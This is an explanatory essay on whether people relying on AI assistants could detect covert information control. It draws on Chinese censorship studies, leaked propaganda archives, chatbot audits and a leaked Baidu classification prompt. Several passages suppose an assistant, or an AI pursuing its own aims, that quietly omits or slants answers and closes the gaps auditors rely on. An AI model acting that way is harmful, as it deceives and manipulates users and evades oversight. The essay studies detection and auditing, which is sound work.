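# Could people living under an AI-run information control regime detect it?

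## The question, the terms and what would count as detection

In an information control regime, one controller shapes what a population can learn, say and coordinate on. The controller sets the regime's aims and may be a state, a company, a small group of people or, in some writings about the future, an AI system pursuing its own aims. Censors have long worked through newspapers, broadcasters and search engines. AI assistants would give them a different instrument, because an assistant writes a new answer for each person and usually nobody else sees it. It is an open question whether people who depended on such assistants could find out that someone was shaping their view of the world.

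Suppose almost everyone in a country gets news, search results and everyday advice from assistants that answer to one controller. After an explosion at a paint factory, a retired nurse who lives nearby asks her assistant what happened. It tells her that a storage tank failed, that four workers are in hospital and that the smoke is harmless. Her neighbour, who has complained about the factory for years, is told that an electrical fault started a small fire, that nobody was badly hurt and that the owners have ordered an inspection. Either answer could be an honest summary of patchy early reports. Both leave out that the workers' families plan to gather outside the town hall on Thursday. Studies of deletions by Chinese censors have found that they are especially keen to remove this sort of message. The neighbours have no reason to suspect anything unless they compare answers, and comparing them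 would show that they differ but not explain why.

No country has an AI-run information control regime today. In a survey across dozens of markets, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10 percent of people use chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, and that 1 percent call them their main source. Google turns off its AI summaries for some breaking-news searches and links to original reporting instead.

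The program at the core of an assistant, a language model, first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developer then trains it further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its own attempts. Before each conversation, the developer also gives it instructions that the user does not see (a system prompt). Separate filters may block a question before it reaches the model or change an answer before it reaches the user. A controller could intervene at any of these points. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that developers disclose only part of the process. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell which step produced a given answer. Slanted source texts, the rankers' preferences and an order from a ministry could all lead to the same sentence about the factory.

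### Inside, and how far inside

A person is "inside" a regime when most of their sources pass through the controller. How far inside they are depends on the border. With an open border, people can freely reach outside sources, and the regime survives only if few do. With a porous border, people can reach outside sources, but doing so takes money, time or skill, or puts them in danger. With a closed border, every source is within the controller's reach.

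People in Russia can still get around the state's internet blocks, but doing so is getting harder. They usually use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through a server elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Crackdown on Bypassing Online Censorship* (2026) describes intensifying blocking of VPN services and their removal from app stores. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the yearly survey by the advocacy group Freedom House, adds that Russia now keeps a register of approved services, including state media, that internet providers are supposed to keep running when the rest of the network is down.

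Iran went further, cutting most of its population off from the internet for about 88 days from February 2026, the longest national shutdown the survey has recorded. By May, providers were selling "Internet Pro" packages that reached the global network, at five times the ordinary price and only to subscribers who accepted surveillance. Two people on the same street could therefore be at different grades, so it makes more sense to apply the grades to individuals than to whole countries.

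Even then the border was not strictly closed, since people could see where the missiles fell and talk to their neighbors. A shutdown also cannot be hidden from the people it cuts off. Detection is harder when the border closes but the assistant keeps answering questions about the outside world as fluently and quickly as before.

### Suspicion, demonstration and public knowledge

"Detection" can mean that one person suspects control, that someone has demonstrated it statistically, or that it is public knowledge, meaning that people know of it and know that others know.

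People can suspect information control on little evidence. Social media users call it a shadow ban when a platform reduces the reach of their posts without telling them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites an American survey on how people conclude that they have been shadow banned. In that survey, 44 percent pointed to a drop in engagement and 42 percent had looked for their posts from a second account. Either sign is consistent with a shadow ban, but engagement can also drop because a week was dull.

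A suspicion is not proved by being widely shared. In January 2026, days after a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business, some users found that they could not send the word "Epstein" in private messages. One of the lead investors was Oracle, whose head is an ally of President Trump, and Trump's past ties to Jeffrey Epstein were a continuing political embarrassment. A censorship hashtag spread and California's governor announced an inquiry. Allyn (2026), in *TikTok is investigating why some users can’t write ‘Epstein’ in messages*, reported that when the American broadcaster NPR tried to send the word, some messages went through and others did not. TikTok denied having any rule against it and was still looking for the cause. The company was also recovering from a data-centre outage, which according to the Free Speech Center made some videos show zero views even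 when people had watched them. At that point users had no good way to tell which explanation was right, because botched censorship and a broken server would have looked much the same on a phone.

To demonstrate interference, someone has to show that the pattern would be unlikely without it. This takes many observations, a comparison group and the skill to analyse both, so demonstrations tend to come from audits, which are planned tests of a system's behaviour by someone other than its operator. A single user has only one stream of answers and cannot see what the answers would have been without interference.

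A successful audit may still change nothing for the population. Philosophers distinguish mutual knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, from common knowledge, where everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on upward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a picnic. Suppose two of the diners have barbecue sauce on their faces. Nobody can see her own face, but everyone can see at least one messy one. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy ones have wiped their faces. At the first ring nobody moves, so each messy diner reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce anywhere and would have wiped at the first ring. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Everyone could already see that at least one diner was messy, but the announcement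 mattered because each now knew that the others had heard it too.

Private assistants are badly suited to producing this effect. Geurts (2024) compares a woman who emails two friends separately to tell them she is coming to town with one who writes to both in a single message. Both friends learn the same fact either way, but only the joint message lets each know that the other has it. A newspaper front page works like the joint message, whereas a thousand assistants, each summarising an audit for one reader, work like the separate emails, and their summaries may differ. A family deciding whether to go to the town hall on Thursday needs to know that the official account is false and to have some confidence that other families know this and will turn up.

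Control can also become public knowledge without statistics. Every Iranian who lost the connection in February could assume that the neighbours had lost it too. They could tell from this that control existed, but not what they were missing.

### False alarms and misses

A test for hidden control can be wrong by indicating control where there is none (a false alarm) or by failing to detect control that exists (a miss). False alarms are easy to make because several innocent things look just like control to the person experiencing them.

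Personalisation means giving different people different content according to what a system knows or infers about them. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with assistants from six developers, in which the users differed only in the political identity they revealed. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored the user's view, while Anthropic's Claude took a position for strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never for anyone else. The six developers are rival companies, not a single controller. A mundane process is probably part of the explanation, since the people who rank answers during training tend to prefer agreeable ones and the model learns to agree.

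A single remembered detail can have a similar effect. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 US midterm elections while holding the search results fixed. A stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. There would be years of such notes about the nurse and her neighbour. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) warns that users may not realise this kind of tailoring happens.

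Chance and error also cause differences. A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and it can get the facts wrong. A difference between answers is hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary when nothing has changed, so Hagar repeated every condition. The law creates differences as well. Australia has barred under-16s from the major social media platforms since December 2025, and Vesteinsson reports that platforms had deleted around 5 million accounts by March. A teenager and a parent in the same house may lawfully see quite different things. A privacy rule could likewise keep the injured workers' names out of both neighbours' answers.

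Professional-looking statistics can still give a false alarm. Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 political accounts on TikTok for most of April 2026 to see whether the platform was suppressing one side on any of three contested subjects. They took 556,946 hourly readings from 2,753 videos. When they pooled the readings on Israel and Palestine, the calculated probability of so large a gap between the sides arising by chance was below 10⁻¹⁴⁰. When they used one figure per account, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.81).

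The pooled analysis fails because it treats each reading of a video's view count as independent, when the count at three o'clock is nearly the same as the count at two. This makes a few dozen accounts look like a vast sample. To measure the resulting error, Ibrahim and Girmay randomly shuffled the accounts' political labels 3,000 times, which removes any real link between politics and reach. A sound test should then find an effect in about 5 percent of the shuffles. The account-level test found one in 4 percent, and the pooled test in 95 percent.

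Their audit could also have missed a tilt in TikTok's feed, because with so few accounts it could exclude only fairly large effects. Even if an account on the favoured side had greater reach than one on the other side in 70 of every 100 pairings, the tilt would have fallen within the margin of error on both subjects with enough data to analyse. Public view counts also cannot show whether a platform demoted a video or viewers were not interested in it. They write that only the platform's own logs could show this.

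The rarer tampering is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller tampers with one subject in a hundred, and that a test catches 80 percent of the tampering but wrongly flags 5 percent of the untouched subjects. Over 10,000 subjects, the test raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms but miss more tampering, which helps a controller who is content with small nudges. Frequent false alarms also help the controller, because the nurse's complaint, if she makes one, will look like all the mistaken ones.

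### The independent reference

The neighbours could get further with an independent reference, which is a source of facts or observations that the controller cannot alter and that they can use to check the answers they receive. The nurse has one if a former colleague tells her in person that eleven workers came onto the ward that night, or if she has a photograph of the smoke on her own camera. A second assistant under the same controller would not be independent, and neither would her own assistant's opinion of a newspaper. The Reuters Institute found that a third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is. In the imagined country, the controller would also control that assessment.

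Neighbours who compare the controller's answers can discover that it treats users unequally, but comparison won't expose a falsehood that everyone received. Both answers come from the controller, so they would match.

Comparing an assistant's answer with a reference can reveal a discrepancy but not the reason for it. If the reference lists eleven admissions and the assistant reported four, the assistant might be controlled, or it might have relied on an early report. Telling these apart takes many discrepancies that lean the same way on subjects that matter to the controller, which raises the same problems with samples and error rates. A controller can also make a reference ineffective without falsifying it. Making a foreign newspaper slow or expensive to reach will keep most readers away, and if an assistant offers to summarise the paper, people may read the summary instead of the unaltered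 original.

A person has more references to check claims against when the border is open to outside information. Someone behind an open border has the whole outside press, while someone behind a nearly closed one has only what they see themselves and what they hear from people they can meet. A reference is also useful to more people when the regime sends everyone the same broadcast, because a single saved recording can then serve as a check for the entire population. If the AI answers each person privately, a saved answer documents only what one person received at one time.

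## Records of deleted posts and experiments with researchers' own posts

The best evidence about what Chinese censors remove comes from posts that researchers copied before the censors reached them. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of such copies and then checked which originals had disappeared. They had not planned to study China. King told the American radio programme The World (2014) that they were testing methods for analysing very large amounts of text when he acquired a database of 11 million Chinese social media posts. Like nearly everyone at the time, they assumed that the censors cut criticism of the state and its leaders.

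### Copying posts before the censors read them

Censorship of Chinese social media has three layers. The "Great Firewall" blocks whole foreign websites, so people use domestic equivalents. Keyword filters stop posts that contain banned words, but people get round them with puns such as "river crab", which in Mandarin sounds like "harmony" in the official slogan "harmonious society". Finally, human censors read published posts and delete some of them. A single site might employ as many as 1,000 censors. King and colleagues studied this last layer because clever phrasing rarely fools a human reader.

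The team chose 85 subjects, including some they expected to be highly sensitive, such as the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and others they expected to be harmless, such as a popular video game. During the first half of 2011, their software searched 1,382 Chinese sites, from Sina's huge blogging service to small local forums, and downloaded posts on these subjects. Computers around the world, some of them inside China, then repeatedly checked whether each post was still online. The software collected 3,674,698 posts, from which the team drew 127,283 at random for closer analysis. Later rounds brought the total collected to 11,382,221.

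The method worked because software usually copied posts before human censors deleted them. To measure how long deletion took, the team followed posts on three subjects almost continuously for nine days: a subway crash in Shanghai, the fall of the politician Bo Xilai, and the murder case against his wife, Gu Kailai. The censors made most of their deletions within 24 hours, and a few after more than five days. Censors at hundreds of companies need a lot of organisation to settle on what to remove and delete it within a day, but software can copy a post in far less time.

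A page might also be missing because a server is broken, which was the difficulty for TikTok's users in January 2026. In China, the researchers had little trouble telling deletions from faults because the censors replaced deleted posts with a notice that the page did not exist, "has been deleted, or is being investigated". The notice sometimes included a drawing of Jingjing and Chacha, the internet police's cartoon mascots.

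### What the deleted posts had in common

The censors removed about 13 percent of posts on average. The researchers had ranked subjects by how sensitive they expected them to be, but this ranking predicted removal rates poorly. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on the subjects ranked highest, 17 percent in the middle group and 16 percent in the lowest.

Events mattered much more. Discussion of a subject tends to stay steady and jump when something happens. King and colleagues found 87 of these jumps and traced each to the event behind it. Some events had collective-action potential, meaning that talk about them could help people organise together, whatever opinion the talk expressed. The team put an event in this category if it involved a protest or a crowd outside the internet, concerned someone who had organised one before, or touched on nationalist feeling that had led to protests. The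 remaining events were government policies, other news, pornography and criticism of the censors. Two people sorted the events independently and agreed on 86 of the 87.

For each burst, the team subtracted the percentage of posts that censors removed at ordinary times from the percentage they removed during the burst. The average difference was 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, −1 for policies and −4 for other news. Censors thus removed a much larger share of posts than usual when people started discussing a riot, but not when they started arguing about food prices. They removed pornography and criticism of the censors at high rates all the time.

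This still left open whether the censors were picking out the hostile posts about a riot and leaving the loyal ones. To find out, the team needed the removal rate for critical posts and for supportive posts separately, and there were too many posts to read. They hand-coded a small sample and used a statistical method to estimate what share of the removed posts, and what share of the survivors, criticised the state. Bayes' rule then converts these shares into the rate they wanted:

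P(removed | critical) = P(critical | removed) × P(removed) / P(critical)

Suppose, in an invented example, that censors remove 800 of 1,000 posts about a riot, and that every post is either critical or supportive. If half of the removed posts and half of the surviving posts are critical, censors have removed 400 of 500 critical posts, or 80 percent, and 80 percent of supportive posts too. If censors were targeting criticism, critical posts would make up a larger share of the removed posts than of the surviving ones. For example, if three quarters of the removed posts and one quarter of the surviving posts were critical, censors would have removed 92 percent of critical posts and 57 percent of supportive ones.

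The real figures looked like the first case. The team examined Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and a bombing in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. Censors removed about 80 percent of posts on these events, whether they criticised the state or supported it. On the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices, censors removed about 10 percent of both critical and supportive posts. Posts drawn at random from all the bursts showed the same pattern.

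One blogger wrote that the officials of a named city all kept mistresses and that its government was shamelessly greedy, and the post stayed up. Another post condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for people who lost their homes, but censors deleted it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, they also deleted a great many posts about salt. A rumour had spread through Zhejiang province that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy salt. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it was drawing crowds that the state had not organised.

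Someone who tested this system by insulting the mayor would have concluded that it restricted little. Selective censorship of this kind is hard to recognise from inside because the criticism it leaves in place looks like evidence of freedom. Chinese users could see from the notices that posts had been removed. To see that the removals mostly affected posts about gatherings, they would have needed thousands of other people's posts, including the deleted ones.

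King and colleagues noted that their software could not collect posts that people decided not to write or that a site blocked before they appeared. They expected these missing posts to be fewer than the ones they collected, but probably more important to the government.

### Testing the censors with new posts

The software missed some posts because they were being held for review. Many Chinese sites automatically check each new post and hold suspicious ones for a censor to read before publication. Researchers who only collect published posts can't see which ones are held, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, studied the process by writing posts themselves.

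They opened two accounts on each of 100 sites. The sites were 97 leading blogging services, which carried 87 percent of the country's blog posts, and the three largest microblogs, which are services similar to Twitter. In three rounds between April and July 2013, the team picked events that people in China were discussing that week and had native speakers write 1,200 different posts about them, modelled on real ones. Four of the events had collective-action potential:

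- A young mother burned herself to death in protest at China's policies in Tibet, and her funeral drew protesters.
- Villagers in Panxu, who thought that officials had underpaid them for farmland taken for a golf course, smashed police cars and seized the local Party secretary.
- Ai Weiwei released an album about his time in detention.
- A clash between Uyghurs and police in Xinjiang left 24 people dead.

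The team compared these with policy events and scandals unrelated to protest, such as a new tax on rents and a fall in the stock market.

The same assistants wrote posts of all types, so personal style could not explain a difference in treatment. Posts about protests and posts about other events contained the same keywords, so a word filter could not explain a difference either. Each account submitted two posts about different events, either criticising the government over a protest and supporting it over a policy, or supporting it over a protest and criticising it over a policy. The team randomly chose each account's pair, the order of the posts and the events they covered. They then used computers inside and outside China to check what had happened to each post.

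Writing about a protest event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points, depending on the event. Criticising the government made no consistent difference. The estimated chance of censorship was higher for posts that took the government's side in six of the 12 events and lower in the other six, and the margin of error included zero difference in all but one case. The experiment reproduced the central result of 2013 without relying on posts that had already passed the automated check.

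The automated check was more widespread than the team had expected, but less effective. Of the 100 sites, 66 used it on at least some posts. They held back 40 percent of everything the team submitted, and 63 percent of what they held back never appeared, so about a quarter of all the posts were never public. The check barely distinguished protest posts from others, and human censors did nearly all of the accurate censoring. The check matched words, and words like "masses", "government" and "corruption" also appear in loyal posts. Posts praising a new policy against corruption used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking the policy, and the sites held back more of them.

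King and colleagues also looked for cases where their theory would fail. In one, a women's rights campaigner had protested against a school principal who took six pupils to a hotel. Other people then posted photographs of themselves with copies of her sign, which thousands might have seen. Because the campaign spread online and not in the street, the theory predicted no extra censorship, and the team found none. They found no clear effect for posts about the yearly democracy march in Hong Kong either. To test how censors treated criticism of the top leader, they collected 82,280 posts about President Xi Jinping's visit to a Beijing bun shop in December 2013, which many people used to complain about corruption, house prices and censorship. Censors removed an estimated 18 percent of the posts that criticised Xi and 14 percent of those that supported him, with overlapping margins of error.

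### Buying the censor's software

For the other half of the 2014 project, the team set up their own social media site in China. They bought a web address, rented server space and installed a popular forum program, including its censorship tools. No one else could use the site, so the only posts they censored were their own.

Interviews with censors had always been risky for everyone involved, and the answers were patchy. As a customer of the software company, the team could ask its support staff, whose job was to answer. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media*, King said that they simply asked, "How do we stay out of trouble with the Chinese government?" and that customer service was terrific. The staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies employed between 50,000 and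 75,000 censors, in addition to government censors.

The program came with its automated check switched off and many options for switching it on. A site's owner could hold posts based on keywords, the forum, the user's internet address or past posts, or the time of day. The company also supplied a list of words to watch for. It matched the words the researchers had inferred from what happened to their own posts, except for a few related to events after the list was made. The variety of options explained why earlier researchers had found contradictory lists of banned words. The government let each company choose its methods and corrected the results afterwards.

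One option on the menu let the owner decide whether users would see that their posts were under review. A site could therefore censor without the notices and cartoon policemen that made detection so straightforward in the 2013 study.

### Is criticism really free?

Later researchers don't seem to doubt that Chinese censors target talk of protests, but they disagree about the other half of the result, that criticism alone makes no difference to whether a post is censored.

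Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, noticed that many of the posts in the 2013 sample dated from periods when the government was asking the public to comment on its proposals. Censors have a reason to leave up criticism that their superiors have asked for. Suppose, to use invented figures, that they remove 5 percent of invited criticism and 25 percent of uninvited criticism. If three quarters of the critical posts in a sample were invited, the overall removal rate would be 10 percent, which would understate how often uninvited criticism is removed. Mixing the two kinds in this way could produce the low rate that King and colleagues reported for policy debates. After reanalysing the 2013 data and studying censorship directives, Gueorguiev and Malesky concluded that the original claim should be made more cautiously.

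King and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their earlier experiment, from 2014, answers part of the objection. It included posts about events on which no ministry had asked for comments, such as a self-immolation in Tibet and a rape case involving the son of a famous military singer. Critical posts on such subjects were no more likely to be censored than supportive ones. The experiment is less useful for determining which criticisms censors object to, because the team wrote about whatever was in the news.

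Shao (2018) pressed this point in *The Dilemma of Criticism*, arguing that real events differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to separate the effect of a protest from the effect of a challenge to the Communist Party's right to rule. In the 2014 experiment, the villagers of Panxu were angry with local officials, whereas the other three protest events called the Party's right to rule into question. Shao invented 22 scenarios, changed only a few words between versions, and asked about 60 Chinese journalists and editors to rate how politically sensitive each would be to publish. They rated challenges to the Party's rule as more sensitive, even after Shao controlled for the potential for protest. Complaints about poor public services made a story more sensitive only when it also challenged the Party. This design isolates the cause better than the 2014 experiment, but it measures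 the judgement of a few dozen news professionals, who may be more careful than a censor working through a queue of blog posts.

*Censoring the Intellectual Public Space in China* (Yan and Li, 2023) analysed the leaked database of a website that republished essays by Chinese intellectuals. The site had kept the articles it took down on official orders, so the database of 144,280 articles from 2000 to 2020 included 5,406 that were no longer public. The site was more likely to remove articles that contradicted official policy, the official version of history or the values the state promotes. It had removed everything by some writers, whatever the subject, and the main predictor of this was an earlier personal attack on the Party's supreme leaders.

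This is hard to reconcile with the mild treatment of posts about Xi and the buns, unless censors apply different standards in different places, as Yan and Li think they do. An insult from an unknown user is one of millions, while a well-known scholar who insults the leader under their own name is publicly defying him. The two methods can also detect different things. King and colleagues followed posts, so a writer whom the state has silenced altogether drops out of their data because they publish nothing new.

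Gallagher and Miller (2021), in *Who not what*, shifted attention further from the text to its author. They studied government manuals and a set of internal instructions that an employee of the microblog Sina Weibo had leaked. The instructions told the company's censors what to hide or delete, and sometimes told them to report a user to the authorities. In the entries for 2012, the strongest predictor of an instruction to report was a reference to how influential the user was. Fast-spreading posts and inflammatory language also mattered, but whether the subject was a protest, criticism of the government or local corruption had no significant effect.

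For example, in March 2012, users were spreading a rumour that the television presenter Yang Lan had become an American citizen. Censors were instructed to delete the claim when small users made it and to report big users who made it. During a taxi strike in Hangzhou the same year, the censors let news of the strike circulate but hid posts that urged other cities to join in.

These findings expose a limit of the earlier methods, but they don't refute King and colleagues, since reporting a user is a different act from deleting a post. Revisiting a page can't reveal that a user was reported to the police, because the report leaves no mark there. The 200 accounts in the 2014 experiment were also new and had almost no followers, so the experiment could test how censors treated obscure users but not how they treated someone with a million followers. If the treatment of a sentence depends on who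 wrote it, researchers have to vary the writer as well as the sentence, and influential writers are hard to fake.

Weibo's censors could also shadow ban a single post, which they called making it "secret". The author got no notice and still saw the post in place, but other people could not see it. A researcher who posts from one computer and checks from another would detect this.

After fifteen years of studying the world's best-documented censorship system, researchers have established that it exists and that it targets mobilisation, but they have not settled what else it targets. Outsiders can show that interference is happening well before they can agree on what rule the censors follow.

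### When there is no published original

All of these studies started with a text that existed before the censor acted on it. When the nurse near the paint factory asks her assistant about the explosion, there is no such text, because the answer already omits the families' plan to gather on Thursday when it reaches her. The 2013 study relied on a gap of up to a day in which computers could copy posts before censors deleted them, and the assistant's answer leaves no such gap.

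The gap between publication and deletion existed because machines were bad at censoring posts. In 2013 King and colleagues judged that no automated method came close to the accuracy of human censors, and a year later they found that keyword filters were delaying posts that praised the government. Language models have largely removed this obstacle because they can interpret a post as soon as someone submits it. A controller could therefore close the gap for ordinary public posts as well as for assistants' answers. King and colleagues also found that private sites tended to publish first and censor later to attract users, while government sites, whose staff could lose their jobs over a mistake, held more posts back. A private site that can check every post instantly could censor before publication without making users wait.

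Counting is also harder with an assistant. The 2013 team could calculate a figure such as 13 percent because the posts were public, which allowed it to establish a total. Only an assistant's operator has a record of all its answers. Researchers can still create a known total by asking the questions themselves, much as the 2014 team wrote its own posts, so the experiment carries over to assistants better than the observational study does. But they would have to record more than whether a post is up or gone. An answer about the factory can mention the gathering, bury it in the last line, call it a rumour or leave it out, and to judge any of these the researchers need to know from another source that families really are planning to meet.

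In one situation, researchers would know what had been left out, because they would have a copy of the original text, as they did in 2014. Suppose that people in the town post notices on a public board, and that most residents rely on their assistants to tell them what is on it. Researchers could put up their own notices, some announcing a gathering and others a jumble sale, and ask volunteers to record which ones their assistants mentioned. The experiment would need many volunteers, and inventing a gathering could do harm. The 2014 team wrote only about real events to avoid disturbing public discussion, and Shao kept the invented scenarios off the internet because posting them would have meant spreading rumours.

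Buying the censor's tools would probably be harder still. Researchers could do this in China because the government had delegated censorship to hundreds of companies, which needed software, manuals and technical support. A controller that ran a single assistant for the whole country would have no such customers, and so no support staff for researchers to contact.

Finally, the researchers needed to work from outside China. They kept their copies where no Chinese official could delete them and published from American universities. They also needed access to Chinese sites, some of which already required a local email address or a connection from a particular place in China. Access has since become more difficult. The Open Technology Fund's *Blocked by Numbers* (2024) reports tests of Chinese-developed social media apps across 58 countries. About three quarters of the apps now require overseas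 users to be identifiable, and in about 35 percent of the tests users met barriers to full access. Under rules like these, a team that wanted 200 accounts could no longer invent the account holders and would have to find 200 real people willing to lend their names to an experiment on the censors.

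## Leaked documents and physical records that contradict official accounts

Researchers can sometimes get evidence about a controller without going in to collect it. The controller's own files may leak, or its claims may conflict with a record it can't alter or has overlooked, such as the light its cities give off at night or the deaths in its local registers.

The best-studied leak came from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province in southern China. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger called Xiaolan published two years of the office's emails. Chinese internet users had long suspected that the government had people pose as ordinary citizens online, and called these writers the "50-cent party" after a rumoured fee of half a yuan per post. Journalists guessed that there were as many as 2 million, but nobody could reliably tell which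 posts were theirs. One team that searched Sina Weibo with statistical tools had found no evidence that they operated on a large scale.

The posts can be identified because their writers emailed copies to the propaganda office to get credit for completing their assignments. Journalists picked out a few examples, but the archive was a jumble of screenshots, spreadsheets, slides and forwarded messages, and no one had analysed it as a whole. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from it for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). More than 200 government bodies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court, had written 99.3 percent of them. The team found no sign that anyone earned 50 cents a post, or any extra pay, or that any accounts were automated.

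### A real campaign that users had misread

Users often accused each other of belonging to the 50-cent party. To see what people thought a government post looked like, King and colleagues collected posts by the accused and sorted them into five types. They then sorted the leaked posts the same way, and later did so with posts from accounts elsewhere in China that they had reason to think were government accounts.

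| Type of post | Written by accused users | Leaked from Zhanggong | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | almost none | 4% |
| Arguing for the government or against its critics | 36% | almost none | 4% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | about 14% | 9% |
| Factual reports | 8% | few | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | about 80% | 64% |

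Almost two thirds of the accused users' posts were taunts or arguments, but the researchers found neither in a random sample of 200 leaked posts. Government posts typically thanked revolutionary martyrs, urged everyone to work harder or declared a love of China. The accused included a comedian, a lawyer, a former World Bank chief economist and a blogger known for criticising the government.

Users were right that a campaign existed, but they looked for it in arguments, which its posters hardly ever joined. The mistake is understandable, because someone who has just lost an argument with an aggressive nationalist has a reason to wonder who is paying him, but little reason to investigate a stranger who posts a tribute to fallen soldiers. Journalists and most academics had made the same mistake, as had King and colleagues before they saw the emails.

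The leaked posts came in bursts. After riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the office sent an email at 5:30 in the afternoon pointing out three popular posts about the violence. By eight o'clock it had told the city government that it had produced hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream" slogan. A burst of 3,500 posts followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at the tomb-sweeping festival, which has a history of protests.

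King and colleagues concluded that the office was trying to distract people by flooding the public space with other content. This fits the deletion studies, in which censors concentrated on talk that could bring people together. But the conclusion about motive is less certain than the finding about what the posts contained. A propaganda office has reasons to post cheerful content on a national holiday whether or not it fears a protest, and the researchers acknowledged that some of the cheerleading might be the routine output of unmotivated staff. They also could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

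### Checking the identification

The emails contained only what the writers chose to report, so they might have left out arguments and included cheerleading. To test this, the team found 498 Weibo accounts named in the emails and downloaded all 167,977 of their posts. About 6 percent were arguments and 51 percent were cheerleading.

Zhanggong might also have been unusual, since it lies in an area that the Communists governed in the 1930s. To study other counties without leaked emails, the team needed a way to recognise government accounts that did not depend on what they posted, because choosing accounts by content would have predetermined the findings about content. They looked for accounts that had commented on or forwarded a post by the county government and had ten followers or fewer. Of the 498 known accounts, 202 met both conditions, and they posted much the same kind of material as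 the rest. Another 829 accounts in Zhanggong also met both conditions. The team then applied the same test in 100 counties, chosen at random from the 1,338 whose governments had a similar presence online.

Finally, the team posed as ordinary users and sent private messages to suspected government writers, writers they knew from the leak, and ordinary users. Each message admired a comment and asked whether its author had any experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Among those who replied, 59 percent of the suspected government writers said yes, compared with 57 percent of the writers known from the leak and 19 percent of the ordinary users.

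These last two groups make the first figure interpretable. If a share p of the suspected accounts really belonged to government writers, the expected percentage of yes answers would be:

57p + 19(1 − p)

The 59 percent who said yes is slightly more than would be expected even if every account were genuine, so the best estimate is that nearly all were. If only 80 percent had been genuine, about 49 percent should have said yes. The team kept the number of respondents secret to protect them, so outsiders can't calculate how firmly the survey rules out that lower share. Only 6.5 percent of the people the team contacted replied.

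The findings received another, unplanned check after a reporter obtained an early draft and the story spread around the world. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, responded with an editorial, published only in Chinese, that defended public opinion guidance as necessary. The editorial implied that the researchers had confused official posts with those of unauthorised groups, but did not otherwise dispute their results. King and colleagues took this as tacit confirmation. The editorial also let Chinese users discuss the practice publicly. On the newspaper's own site, 82 percent of the comments that expressed an opinion supported the government's practice, but on Weibo only 30 percent did and 63 percent were critical.

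### From one district to 448 million posts

The study's best-known number is its estimate that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. The calculation has four steps:

- The archive contained 30,215 posts from a single year.
- It also contained 202 of the 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that fitted the two conditions. If it held the same fraction of all the fabricated posts, the district's total was 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202, or about 154,000.
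- Zhanggong had about 290,000 internet users, which makes 0.531 posts per user. Applying this rate to about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 10.65 million posts.
- Dividing 10.65 million by 14.68 million internet users in Jiangxi gives 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gives 448 million.

The last two steps use different figures for the number of internet users in Jiangxi. With the same figure in both, the rate would stay at 0.531 and the national total would be about 328 million. A bigger uncertainty is whether one district's habits are representative of the whole country's. The estimate suggests that the posts numbered in the hundreds of millions, but it isn't more precise than that.

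### What has leaked about AI-assisted control

More recent leaks concern the use of AI to classify what people write, to profile them and to influence them.

The first was a dataset that the blogger Marc Hofer found on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese search company Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that it held about 133,000 items, and China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) describes a sample of them. Each item combined an article with the same instruction, which told a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The three highest-priority categories were military matters, social developments and current affairs. Social developments included emergencies and disputes over people's livelihoods, so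 the explosion at the nurse's paint factory would have belonged there.

Readers could test the leaked instruction themselves. When China Media Project pasted it and an article into Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read. But the leaked data did not include what happened to articles afterwards, so it is evidence of monitoring, not deletion. It remains unclear who wrote the instruction or whether a regulator had asked for it.

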